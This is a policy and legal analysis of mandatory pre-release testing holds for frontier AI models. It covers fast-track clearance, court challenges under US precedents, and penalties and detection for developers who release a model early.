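Merrell used investigators to distribute thalidomide, which shows why the rule would need a fixed limit on the number of partners, with their names filed in advance. The track helps defenders and earns the developer some early revenue, but the testers still have to work until day 30.

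### How many tester days a fast track saves

CAISI's two hypothetical teams of seven supply 730 team-days a year. If each model occupies one team for its whole hold, the earlier guess of 25 notices a year would require 750 team-days with every hold lasting 30 days, and the teams would fall steadily behind. Each model cleared on day 7 would free 23 team-days, or 161 days of individual testers' time.

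| Models leaving on day 7 | Team-days needed | Team-days saved | Individual tester-days saved | Average wait for a free team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 0 | 0 | Grows without limit |
| 5 (20%) | 635 | 115 | 805 | 45 days |
| 10 (40%) | 520 | 230 | 1,610 | 14 days |
| 15 (60%) | 405 | 345 | 2,415 | 5 days |

The waiting times come from the same queueing approximation as the earlier estimates for CAISI. At 40%, the fast track frees almost a third of the two teams' yearly capacity. But a model that waits 14 days for a team cannot leave the hold on day 7. The testers would therefore have to screen new arrivals first, and the harder cases would wait somewhat longer than the average.

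Ending a hold early also lets some flaws through. Suppose an ordinary model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause a $50 billion loss and take 10 days on average to find, and each day of delay costs $5 million. The earlier formula then gives a 30-day hold. Ending it on day 7 saves $115 million, but by then testers have found only half of the flaws, compared with 95% by day 30. The saving outweighs the added risk only if the chance of a serious flaw is below about 0.5%, a quarter of the chance for an ordinary model.

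A small update might well meet that standard. A model weaker than those already public might also meet it, if three-quarters of the harm would happen without that model. A clean record alone almost certainly would not be enough. The possible loss is larger for published weights, so the standard is correspondingly stricter, and they should be released before the hold ends only if equally capable weights are already public.

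Random audits would make gaming riskier. If the testers picked two of the ten early models and tested them for the remaining 23 days after release, the audits would take 46 team-days, a fifth of the time saved. They would work best for online services.

### What the AI proposals provide

None of the American texts that set a fixed wait has a fast track. Among these, the lack of one matters most in Senator Warner's bill, which would make even a trivial update wait the full 21 days if it counted as a new model. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set no fixed wait, though the FRONTIER Act's list of changes that require a new risk assessment could help define a small update. Descriptions of the MONITOR Act's licences do not mention a fast track, and a licensing system with no deadline would need one most.

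The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to early clearance. A developer that has signed it can skip outside evaluation of a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. The developer makes the comparison itself, partly using quick benchmarks. Europe has no hold period, so the rule shortens only the testing.

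Adding early termination to Warner's bill would take one sentence giving the NSA the power to end the 21-day hold early. The FTC suspended early termination for what it said would be a brief period, and the suspension lasted four years, so the sentence should also require the NSA to answer each request by a fixed deadline and explain any refusal.

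## From hold to prohibition: proof, appeal and the courts

If testers find something serious, the government needs a way to keep the model off the market after the hold ends. American law offers two models for this. In merger review, the government asks a judge for an injunction, a court order that forbids the deal. In drug trials and export control, an agency issues the order itself, and a company that objects has to challenge it. Judges have ruled on both routes, mostly in cases about films, wind farms and job-training grants. None of the rulings discussed here concerned an AI model, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

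### Who has to persuade the judge

A preliminary injunction lasts until the full trial. To get one from a federal court, a party must usually show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction serves the public interest. Courts apply a lighter test when the FTC sues to stop a merger, and do not require it to prove irreparable harm.

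Under a merger-style AI law, the government would have to meet this test to stop Heron's release. Under an agency-order law, Heron would already be off the market, and Calder would have to meet the test to release it. If the evidence on 3 March were evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof would lose, so the same judge could allow Heron's release under the first law and keep it blocked under the second.

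Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese spinning mill asked for an injunction after the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist over forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused, partly out of deference to the executive branch on foreign affairs and security. A developer challenging an AI order would have to prove its case to a judge already inclined to accept the government's view. Anthropic's draft bill would remove that deference.

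The injunction test suits uncertain catastrophes badly because it requires harm to be likely. In the earlier example, a serious flaw would cost $10 billion and each day of delay $5 million, so blocking Heron for another 30 days would cost $150 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a serious flaw is above 1.5%, assuming that the testers find and repair the flaw in that time. A judge who required harm to be more likely than not would demand a chance above 50%, more than 30 times as high. The government would lose before that judge even after the simulated break-in, which raised the chance to 20% in the example.

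Congress could fix this by changing what the government has to prove. Testers can show that a novice with Heron can probably break into a network like a hospital's, even though they cannot show that someone will probably use Heron to attack a hospital. The statute could make proof of the model's ability sufficient grounds for a stop. But lawmakers would have to describe the dangerous abilities in advance, and nobody will foresee all of them.

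The choice of route also determines which side a slow court hurts. An agency order keeps Heron off the market while the case continues, whereas a court procedure with no hold, as in Anthropic's draft, lets Calder release it in the meantime. Merger law divides the burden of delay between the two sides by imposing a fixed wait.

### A licence to show a film

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, tested Maryland's film censorship law by showing a French film about the Irish revolution without submitting it to the state's censors, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Freedman v. Maryland*. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

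American courts are very suspicious of *prior restraints*, rules that stop expression before it reaches an audience. The justices did not forbid film licensing altogether, but they required three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within "a specified brief period", the censor has to either issue a licence or go to court. Any ban before the judge rules may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed time that allows a sound decision.
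- The court has to reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of these. The censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor who lost had to sue. In the only reported case with known timings, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in all three reported cases. That is a small sample, and exhibitors probably appealed only when they had a good case. But the justices saw a general danger in leaving the decision to people whose job is to censor.

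The justices set no exact time limit, but they pointed to a New York procedure against obscene books that they had upheld earlier. Under that procedure, the hearing came one day after the parties had set out their positions, and the judge ruled within two days of the hearing's end. In 1968, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that let officials take 50 to 57 days before going to court.

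If these rules applied to AI models, a licensing system with no deadline would fail, however good the testers' reasons were. An emergency order that left the developer to sue might also fail. A merger-style rule would fit well because the government would have to clear the model or go to court by a fixed date. Holds of 21, 30 or 45 days are shorter than Chicago's 50, while the 90 days in the early draft of the June order is much longer. The extendable hold suggested earlier could run to day 90, but the later days would probably need a judge's approval.

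Film censorship is a strict standard for model testers, because a censor can watch a film in an afternoon and a model takes weeks to test. The justices accepted that time limits should suit the industry, so a court might well allow 30 days of actual testing. It would be less likely to accept the 160-day queue estimated earlier for an understaffed CAISI. The justices also suggested letting exhibitors submit films early enough to resolve any dispute before opening night. A developer could do the same only if the model were already final.

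In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require these safeguards for a park permit system that applied regardless of what speakers would say. To claim them, a developer would therefore have to show that a model is speech and that the hold targets its content.

### Are model weights speech?

The leading precedent is about an encryption program called Snuffle, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote in the 1990s. The government told him that he needed an export licence to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that Snuffle's *source code*, the version that programmers read and write, was protected speech, and it struck down the licensing rules because they lacked Freedman's safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but there was no time limit after a referral, and the courts could not review the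 result.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the ruling does not bind other courts and did not extend to *object code*, the version of a program that only a machine reads. The paper compares weights to object code because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. It argues that the Constitution probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write and debate, but not the weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

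EFF, the digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Others focus on what models produce. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two established rights, the public's right to receive information from any source and the right of editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently confirmed for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice*. On this view, a developer exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and sets guardrails. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on the same ruling to argue for the strictest form of judicial review. These arguments cover online services as well as published weights.

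The law professor Peter Salib replies that a model's output is not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through it. He would still give AI some protection, as courts do when the government regulates loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak.

Two other appeals courts have taken a middle position that courts seem most likely to apply to AI. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the judges accepted that code can be expressive but gave weight to what it does when someone runs it. The *Corley* judges upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

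On that approach, a hold is easiest to defend when the model can break into a network by itself, because the government is then regulating what a machine does. If the danger is that the model explains how to grow a virus, the government is trying to stop people from reading something, which is much closer to censorship. A hold based on a chatbot's political answers, which much of China's testing examines, would almost certainly fail in court.

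The permissible length of a hold therefore depends on which of three approaches courts take. If weights are not speech, Congress can choose 21 days or 90 with little interference from judges. If courts follow *Corley*, the government has to show that the hold serves an important purpose and burdens no more speech than necessary. A hold should pass that test if testers make full use of the time and end the hold early for harmless models. If *Freedman* applies in full, the government probably has less than 50 days, including extensions, before it must go to court.

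Lawmakers who cannot tell which view the courts will adopt could design for the strictest one. Testers would then have less time and would sometimes have to go before a judge with incomplete results. But under a looser design, a court might strike down the whole scheme in its first big case.

### Seeing the evidence

The Constitution also requires *due process*, a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. The most relevant case is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, mentioned earlier on CFIUS's unclassified evidence. On security grounds, the President ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought in Oregon.

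In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the order had violated Ralls' rights. The government had to at least tell Ralls about its action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence (Ropes & Gray, 2014). Ralls had already met with CFIUS and submitted material, but according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the judges found this insufficient because Ralls could not tailor its submission to concerns it had never heard.

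The rule on access to unclassified evidence came from older cases about groups that the State Department had labelled terrorist organisations. Midpage's copy of *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) lists these cases. If such groups may see the unclassified evidence in their cases, an AI developer has a strong claim to see it in its own.

The developer would first need a property interest, though. According to JD Supra, Ralls had one because it already owned the projects, whereas most foreign buyers file with CFIUS before closing. Anthropic's position in June was close to that of Ralls because Fable 5 was already on sale. A developer with an unreleased model owns the weights but may have no right to release them, especially if a statute requires permission first. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and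 when the entitlement begins.

Ralls sets no timetable, and the steel companies' complaint about CFIUS's late letter suggests how much one matters. A 30-day hold leaves even less time, so the statute has to set the dates.

The government may also withhold classified evidence from the developer. If the test results were as secret as the June order's benchmark, the right to see unclassified evidence would be of little use. A workable rule would need security clearances for a few of the developer's staff, an unclassified summary from the testers, and a judge who had read the full file to check that the summary was fair.

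The TikTok litigation suggests how fast courts can handle a case with speech claims and secret evidence. TikTok challenged the law requiring its sale in May 2024, and the D.C. Circuit took seven months to decide. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, 30 days after agreeing to hear the case, without relying on the government's classified evidence. Seven months would be far too long to hold a new model during court review, but 30 days would be tolerable.

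### Why export-control orders are hard to challenge

In June, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government does not publish such letters. They take effect immediately, without public consultation.

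A company that receives an order like the June letter has few ways to fight it. Federal agencies normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires public consultation on new rules and lets people ask a court to overturn an unreasonable decision. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts export-control decisions from both requirements, with two exceptions that do not cover such an order. According to the National Academies, the 1979 export law already had this exemption and was the only major export statute that did.

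Only *ultra vires* review remains, in which a court decides whether the agency has clearly exceeded its legal powers. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit required proof that the agency had "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", so an ordinary legal mistake is not enough. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and ruled against FedEx.

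The Chinese mill lost for the same reason. The export statute tells Commerce to list foreign companies that threaten security in certain ways, which do not include human-rights abuse. But it also lets Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and the judges found that this general clause was enough to support listing the mill.

Anthropic would have had better arguments than the mill. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a customer who types a question into an online model receives an export, because the customer never sees the weights or the code. It also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, yet applied to all foreign nationals. But most of these points are about Commerce breaking its own regulations, and the judges in the mill's case questioned whether such a breach could ever support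 ultra vires review.

Constitutional claims are still possible where ordinary review is unavailable, so due process and free speech matter most in those cases. For example, the law on foreign investment bars courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the *Ralls* judges heard a claim about the fairness of the process, as vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* explains.

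The only party known to have sued over the June letter is a customer, Legion LegalTech. Its product relied on Fable 5, and it claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It filed on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

Officials will be tempted to use export controls even if Congress creates a proper hold, because the controls are faster and nearly immune from review. Moloney (2025) found that the export blacklist often lacks transparency and involves long delays. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the June letter had a plausible legal basis but called on Congress to set standards and define a process. That process would do little to constrain officials if they could switch to an export letter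 whenever they missed a deadline.

### When the government misses its deadline

Many statutes provide that an agency "shall" decide within a certain number of days but don't specify a consequence for missing the deadline. The Labor Department had 120 days to decide whether Pierce County, in Washington State, had misspent job-training grants. For one grant it took almost two and a half years. The county argued that the Department had lost its power to recover the money.

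In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency does not lose its power to act merely by missing a statutory deadline. The justices were reluctant to make the public suffer for officials' delay when a milder remedy was available, such as a lawsuit to make the agency act. The Court confirmed in 2003 that a statute saying an agency "shall" act by a certain date does not by itself end the agency's power after that date, but it left open the possibility that a statute could end that power without expressly saying so.

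Suppose an AI statute required testers to decide on Heron within 30 days but did not say what happens if they are late. The testers miss the 3 March deadline and prohibit Heron's release on 17 March. Calder would argue that their power had expired, and under *Brock* it would probably lose. If Calder had launched Heron in the meantime, it would have to withdraw it. The water-permit law avoids this doubt by stating that a state that misses the deadline loses its power to decide, which is why the states in the Klamath dam case lost theirs.

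The export-control exemption also removes the usual right to sue over unreasonable delay, so a company waiting for an export licence for its model could not sue on that ground. In *Brock*, the justices indicated that the people a deadline protects can also sue if it is missed, which lends some support to the earlier suggestion that a worried hospital be allowed to ask for a decision.

### The clauses these rulings imply

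| Clause | What it should provide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A closed list of dangerous abilities, with no general clause for "other" reasons | The general clause in the export law defeated the Chinese mill |
| Proof | The government shows that the model more likely than not has a listed ability that its safeguards do not contain | *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor |
| Written reasons | Provisional findings by day 15, and an unclassified explanation with any request to block | *Ralls* |
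| Time limit for testers | 30 days from complete notice, including time in the queue; then clear the model or go to court | *Freedman* and *Teitel* |
| Time limit for the judge | The hold continues for up to 14 days while the judge decides | *Freedman* allows only a short, fixed restraint |
| Missed deadline | The developer may release an online service, and later orders need new evidence; for weights, the developer may sue the next day for a decision | *Brock* |
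| Other powers | Officials may not use export controls to prolong a hold that has expired, unless they have new evidence | Section 4821 |

The numbers of days are judgments, since no ruling sets them. The closed list is the riskiest part, because it would not cover a model with an unforeseen ability. Congress could let the government issue an emergency order in that case, which would take effect immediately but lapse after three working days unless the government had filed in court.

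Appeals should go first to a trial judge. Appeals courts, which review CFIUS cases, work from a written record, and a 30-day test produces barely any record. A trial judge can hear the testers and the developer's engineers explain why they disagree about a result. Either side could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, with a deadline of a few weeks. The FDA's procedure, in which a sponsor first appeals to the division that imposed the hold, would be a poor model.

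Under these clauses, the testers would tell Calder about the simulated break-in by 16 February. On 3 March the government would ask the judge to block Heron, and the judge would have until 17 March, the day the testers finish, to rule. If the testers showed that a novice could use Heron to break into real networks, the judge could keep it off the market until Calder repaired the safeguards a week later. If the result was reassuring, Calder could launch the next morning, two weeks later than planned.

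## Penalties for releasing too early

A judge's ruling on 17 March does little good if Calder already launched Heron on 10 March, so a hold needs a penalty for breaking it. Merger law and foreign-investment law both have public records of fines, although few of the cases involve a company that refused to wait.

### What companies have paid

A court can fine a company up to $53,088 for each day it breaks the merger waiting period, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because the government shutdown had left them without the October price data the law requires. The freeze also covers fines for breaking export controls, which Commerce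 used against Anthropic, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

Lawyers call a breach of the merger wait *gun jumping*. The largest penalty for it came in January 2025, when the oil producers XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million. Verdun, which shared its management with XCL, was buying EP for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, EP let the buyers start running its business during the wait, before the deal had closed, by stopping its planned drilling, helping to manage its customer contracts in Utah and coordinating its prices in Texas. This lasted 94 days in 2021, until the companies amended their agreement.

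XCL and Verdun together paid $2.8 million, and EP, the seller, paid the same (Gibson Dunn, 2025). At today's maximum daily penalty, 94 days would cost about $5 million, so each side paid a little over half of that. The total was 0.4% of the deal's price. The companies also had to appoint a compliance officer and run yearly antitrust training, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal*. The settlement came more than three years after the conduct ended, by which time a frontier model would be long out of date.

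Gun-jumping cases are rare. This was the FTC's first in decades, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC imposes first gun jumping penalty in 25 years* (2025), though the Justice Department had settled one with Legends Hospitality for $3.5 million a few months earlier.

CFIUS lists nine penalties between 2018 and 2024, worth about $91 million in total. T-Mobile paid $60 million of that. It had signed a security agreement to get its merger with Sprint cleared, then failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly. BNN Bloomberg's *US watchdog Cfius discloses $60 million fine against T-Mobile* (2024) reported T-Mobile's statement that technical problems had affected a few law-enforcement requests for information. The next largest fine, $18 million, went to companies that had not moved sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. The foreign buyer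 also agreed to sell its stake in that subsidiary.

Failing to file is the CFIUS breach most like launching an AI model without notice, but none of the nine fines was for that. Eight were for breaking conditions or orders, and one was for a notice that contained forged documents. When a first-time offender missed a mandatory filing and did no harm, CFIUS sent a warning letter.

### A fine of $100,000 a day

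Senator Warner's bill, S.5061, would fine a provider at least $100,000 for each day its model is on sale in breach of the 21-day access rule. Over 21 days, the fines would total at least $2.1 million.

Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). At that rate it takes in $2.1 million every 16 minutes. Penalties under other rules and bills are also small relative to that revenue. S.2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill that would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before deployment, would set a minimum fine ten times as high. The July FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

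| Rule | Fine per day | Over 21 days | Time Anthropic needs to take in the 21-day sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger waiting period | At most $53,088 | $1.1 million | 9 minutes |
| S.5061 | At least $100,000 | $2.1 million | 16 minutes |
| S.2938 | At least $1 million | $21 million | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | At most $1 million per violation | $21 million for one violation | 2 hours 44 minutes |

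The comparison overstates the temptation to break the rule because it uses revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. A hold also delays only one model while the company keeps selling its others. Still, 21 days of revenue is about $3.9 billion, so an early launch that raised sales by 0.1% over that period would bring in more than the minimum fine. Using the nine-month total of $33.2 billion in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) lowers the daily figure only to about $122 million.

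A fixed fine also shrinks relative to a developer's revenue as the developer grows. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, so the same fine would have been about twelve times as large a share of its revenue in 2025. A $2.1 million fine might ruin a start-up with one model. Setting the fine as a share of the developer's revenue would avoid both problems. The bill allows a larger fine but gives courts no guidance on when to impose one.

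The fine could also continue after 21 days. King & Spalding reads it as running for as long as the model is available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so a developer's fine could depend on how fast the NSA works.

The notice clause weakens the penalty further. Before enforcing the rule, the Attorney General must give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. Suppose Calder launches Heron on 1 February without telling anyone, and the notice arrives on 8 February. Calder gives the NSA the weights that day, keeps selling until 15 February, then withdraws Heron. Nothing in the text seems to stop the 21 days from running while the model is still on sale, so Calder could relaunch on 1 March, having sold Heron for 14 days. If Calder had followed the rule and handed over the weights on 1 February, it would have launched on 22 February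 and sold Heron for only seven days by 1 March. If a cured breach draws no fine, which appears to be the point of the clause, Calder would gain seven days of sales by breaking the rule.

The bill handles published weights even worse. Its daily fine applies only while a model "controlled by that person" is available. A developer could argue that it lost control of the weights once others had copied them, so it owes one day's fine or none. It couldn't cure the breach by withdrawing the model, but with so small a fine it might not need to. A better clause would set a single large fine for publishing weights during a hold and offer the seven days to cure a breach only to developers who had given notice and made a minor mistake, such as miscounting the days.

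### What counts as a release

Nobody can prove a breach without knowing which act ended the wait, and Warner's bill doesn't specify one.

An early release is easiest to establish when the developer publishes the weights, because a file appears on a public site at a known time. But a developer could also send the weights to anyone who fills in a form, so the rule should cover any copy that leaves the developer's control, except copies for testers.

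For an online service, the obvious trigger is the first outside customer, but it can be hard to decide what that customer received. Anthropic built Fable 5 on the same architecture as its restricted Mythos system and added safeguards that pass risky requests to an older model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. If testers cleared such a model only with those safeguards on, and the developer switched them off the next day, the public would get something the testers had never approved. Removing a safeguard should therefore count as a new release.

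Partner previews are a borderline case. S.2938 defines "deploy" to include providing access to a system, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so read literally it would cover a preview for one hospital. The July FRONTIER Act exempts sharing mainly for evaluation. The companies in the oil case violated the waiting period without ever closing their deal, which suggests asking what the partner does with the model. A bank that uses Heron to look for security flaws in its own network is evaluating it, but one that uses it to answer customers already has the product.

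A leak is not a release by the developer, but exempting all leaks from penalties would reward poor security and encourage developers to stage them. The July FRONTIER Act lists unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. A penalty rule could add a fine only for developers who did not take reasonable care to protect the weights.

Internal use is the hardest case to define. The June directive treated it as access, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A statute that exempts internal use has to specify whether the exemption covers contractors and sister companies, and whether it covers a developer that sells the model's work without giving customers access to the model. For example, Calder could use Heron to test a customer's network or write the customer's software.

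### What each remedy can undo

A *fine* can't undo an early release, but it can remove the profit from breaking the rule. A developer motivated only by money will wait if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain. Suppose early release is worth $5 million a day to Calder, the cost of delay assumed earlier. A public launch is almost certain to attract attention, so a fine slightly above $5 million a day would be enough, about 50 times the bill's minimum. For a quiet preview with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $50 million a day. Even a fine that large would only cancel Calder's expected gain and wouldn't make it account for the harm to others.

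Forced withdrawal works quickly for an online service, as it did with Fable 5, but it cannot erase what people have learned from the model. Warner's bill does not expressly authorize an order to withdraw a model. The fine gives a developer a reason to withdraw, but one willing to pay it can keep selling.

*Loss of government contracts* also comes too late to undo a release. It would hurt a developer with large federal customers but have little effect on one with none. Agencies would also lose a tool they may be using for their own defence. A White House could use a minor breach to drop a company it disliked, so the penalty should have a fixed length and the developer should be able to challenge it in court.

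Court orders can stop a release from spreading, for example by barring the developer from adding customers or publishing the weights of a model that is already online. A developer that disobeys risks contempt of court, which can bring growing daily fines. This makes an order more effective than a fixed fine against a company that treats fines as a cost of business.

*Personal liability* applies to the executive who decides to launch. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the July FRONTIER Act provides civil penalties of up to $10 million and prison terms of up to ten years for violating an emergency order. A company can pay its executive's fine, but the executive must serve any prison term. The threat of prison also makes vague definitions more dangerous, because an executive might honestly think a preview for ten customers was not a release. That executive shouldn't face prison, and a court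 would probably insist on proof that the breach was deliberate.

CFIUS can also require an offender to file its future deals for up to five years, including those for which filing is normally voluntary. An AI rule could similarly take away the offender's right to early clearance or add 30 days to its next hold. At $5 million a day, the extra hold would cost Calder $150 million, and the cost would rise as the developer grew, without Congress having to update a figure. But the extra hold could also delay a safer model, and it would not deter a company that planned no further releases.

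None of these remedies can recall published weights. After such a release, a court could do the most good by ordering help for the people at risk. It could require Calder to tell the testers everything it knows about Heron's hacking abilities and to pay for patches at the hospitals and utilities most exposed to Heron.

### Developers abroad and anonymous uploads

CFIUS can fine foreign owners because the American business they bought is under American jurisdiction. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights from a server in China may have no American assets to seize and no staff to summon. The same laboratory might pay a fine if it also sold an online service to American customers, since it could lose those sales.

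Otherwise, the government can only act against Americans who handle the model. Congress could bar American cloud companies and model-sharing sites from hosting a covered model whose developer had skipped the hold. That would inconvenience honest users, while a criminal could still download the model from a foreign site. The rule should apply to whoever controlled the training, so that an American developer like Calder could not evade it by releasing Heron through a subsidiary abroad.

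If someone uploads a model anonymously, the government does not know whom to fine. Testers could compare the file with the models they had received, and even an altered copy might keep enough of the original to identify it. But they would have no copy from a developer that never gave notice, and a match would not show who uploaded the file. Under Warner's bill the NSA would also hold the weights, so Calder could blame the government for the leak. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help trace the source, unless the uploader removed the differences through further training.

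### How anyone would notice

A public launch is easy to detect. Under Warner's bill, NIST could compare its registry of public frontier models with the NSA's record of the models it had received, and question any developer listed only in the registry. But the fine applies to the access duty, not to registration, so a developer that skipped both would pay no more than one that registered but gave no access. And because the bill defines covered models by ability, a developer could say it had not realised its model was covered, and someone would then have to test the model after launch to find out whether it was.

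Quiet previews and internal use are much harder to see from outside, so most evidence would have to come from employees, partners or rivals. CFIUS publishes an address for tips and voluntary disclosures, and treats prompt self-reporting as a reason for leniency. California lawmakers, by contrast, amended SB 53, the state's frontier AI bill, to remove contractors from its whistleblower protections, make summaries of internal-use risk assessments confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Contractors may be among the few people outside the permanent staff who see a model before its release.

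Penalty records include only the breaches that officials caught and chose to punish. In August 2024, officials said that CFIUS had issued six penalties in 18 months, triple the number from 1975 to 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). CFIUS says it put more staff and resources into enforcement, which probably explains the increase better than a rise in dishonesty among companies. Similarly, if an AI hold led to no fines in its first years, that could mean that every developer waited or that nobody was checking. Auditors could find out by checking the access logs of a few randomly chosen models each year to see who used each one before its hold ended.
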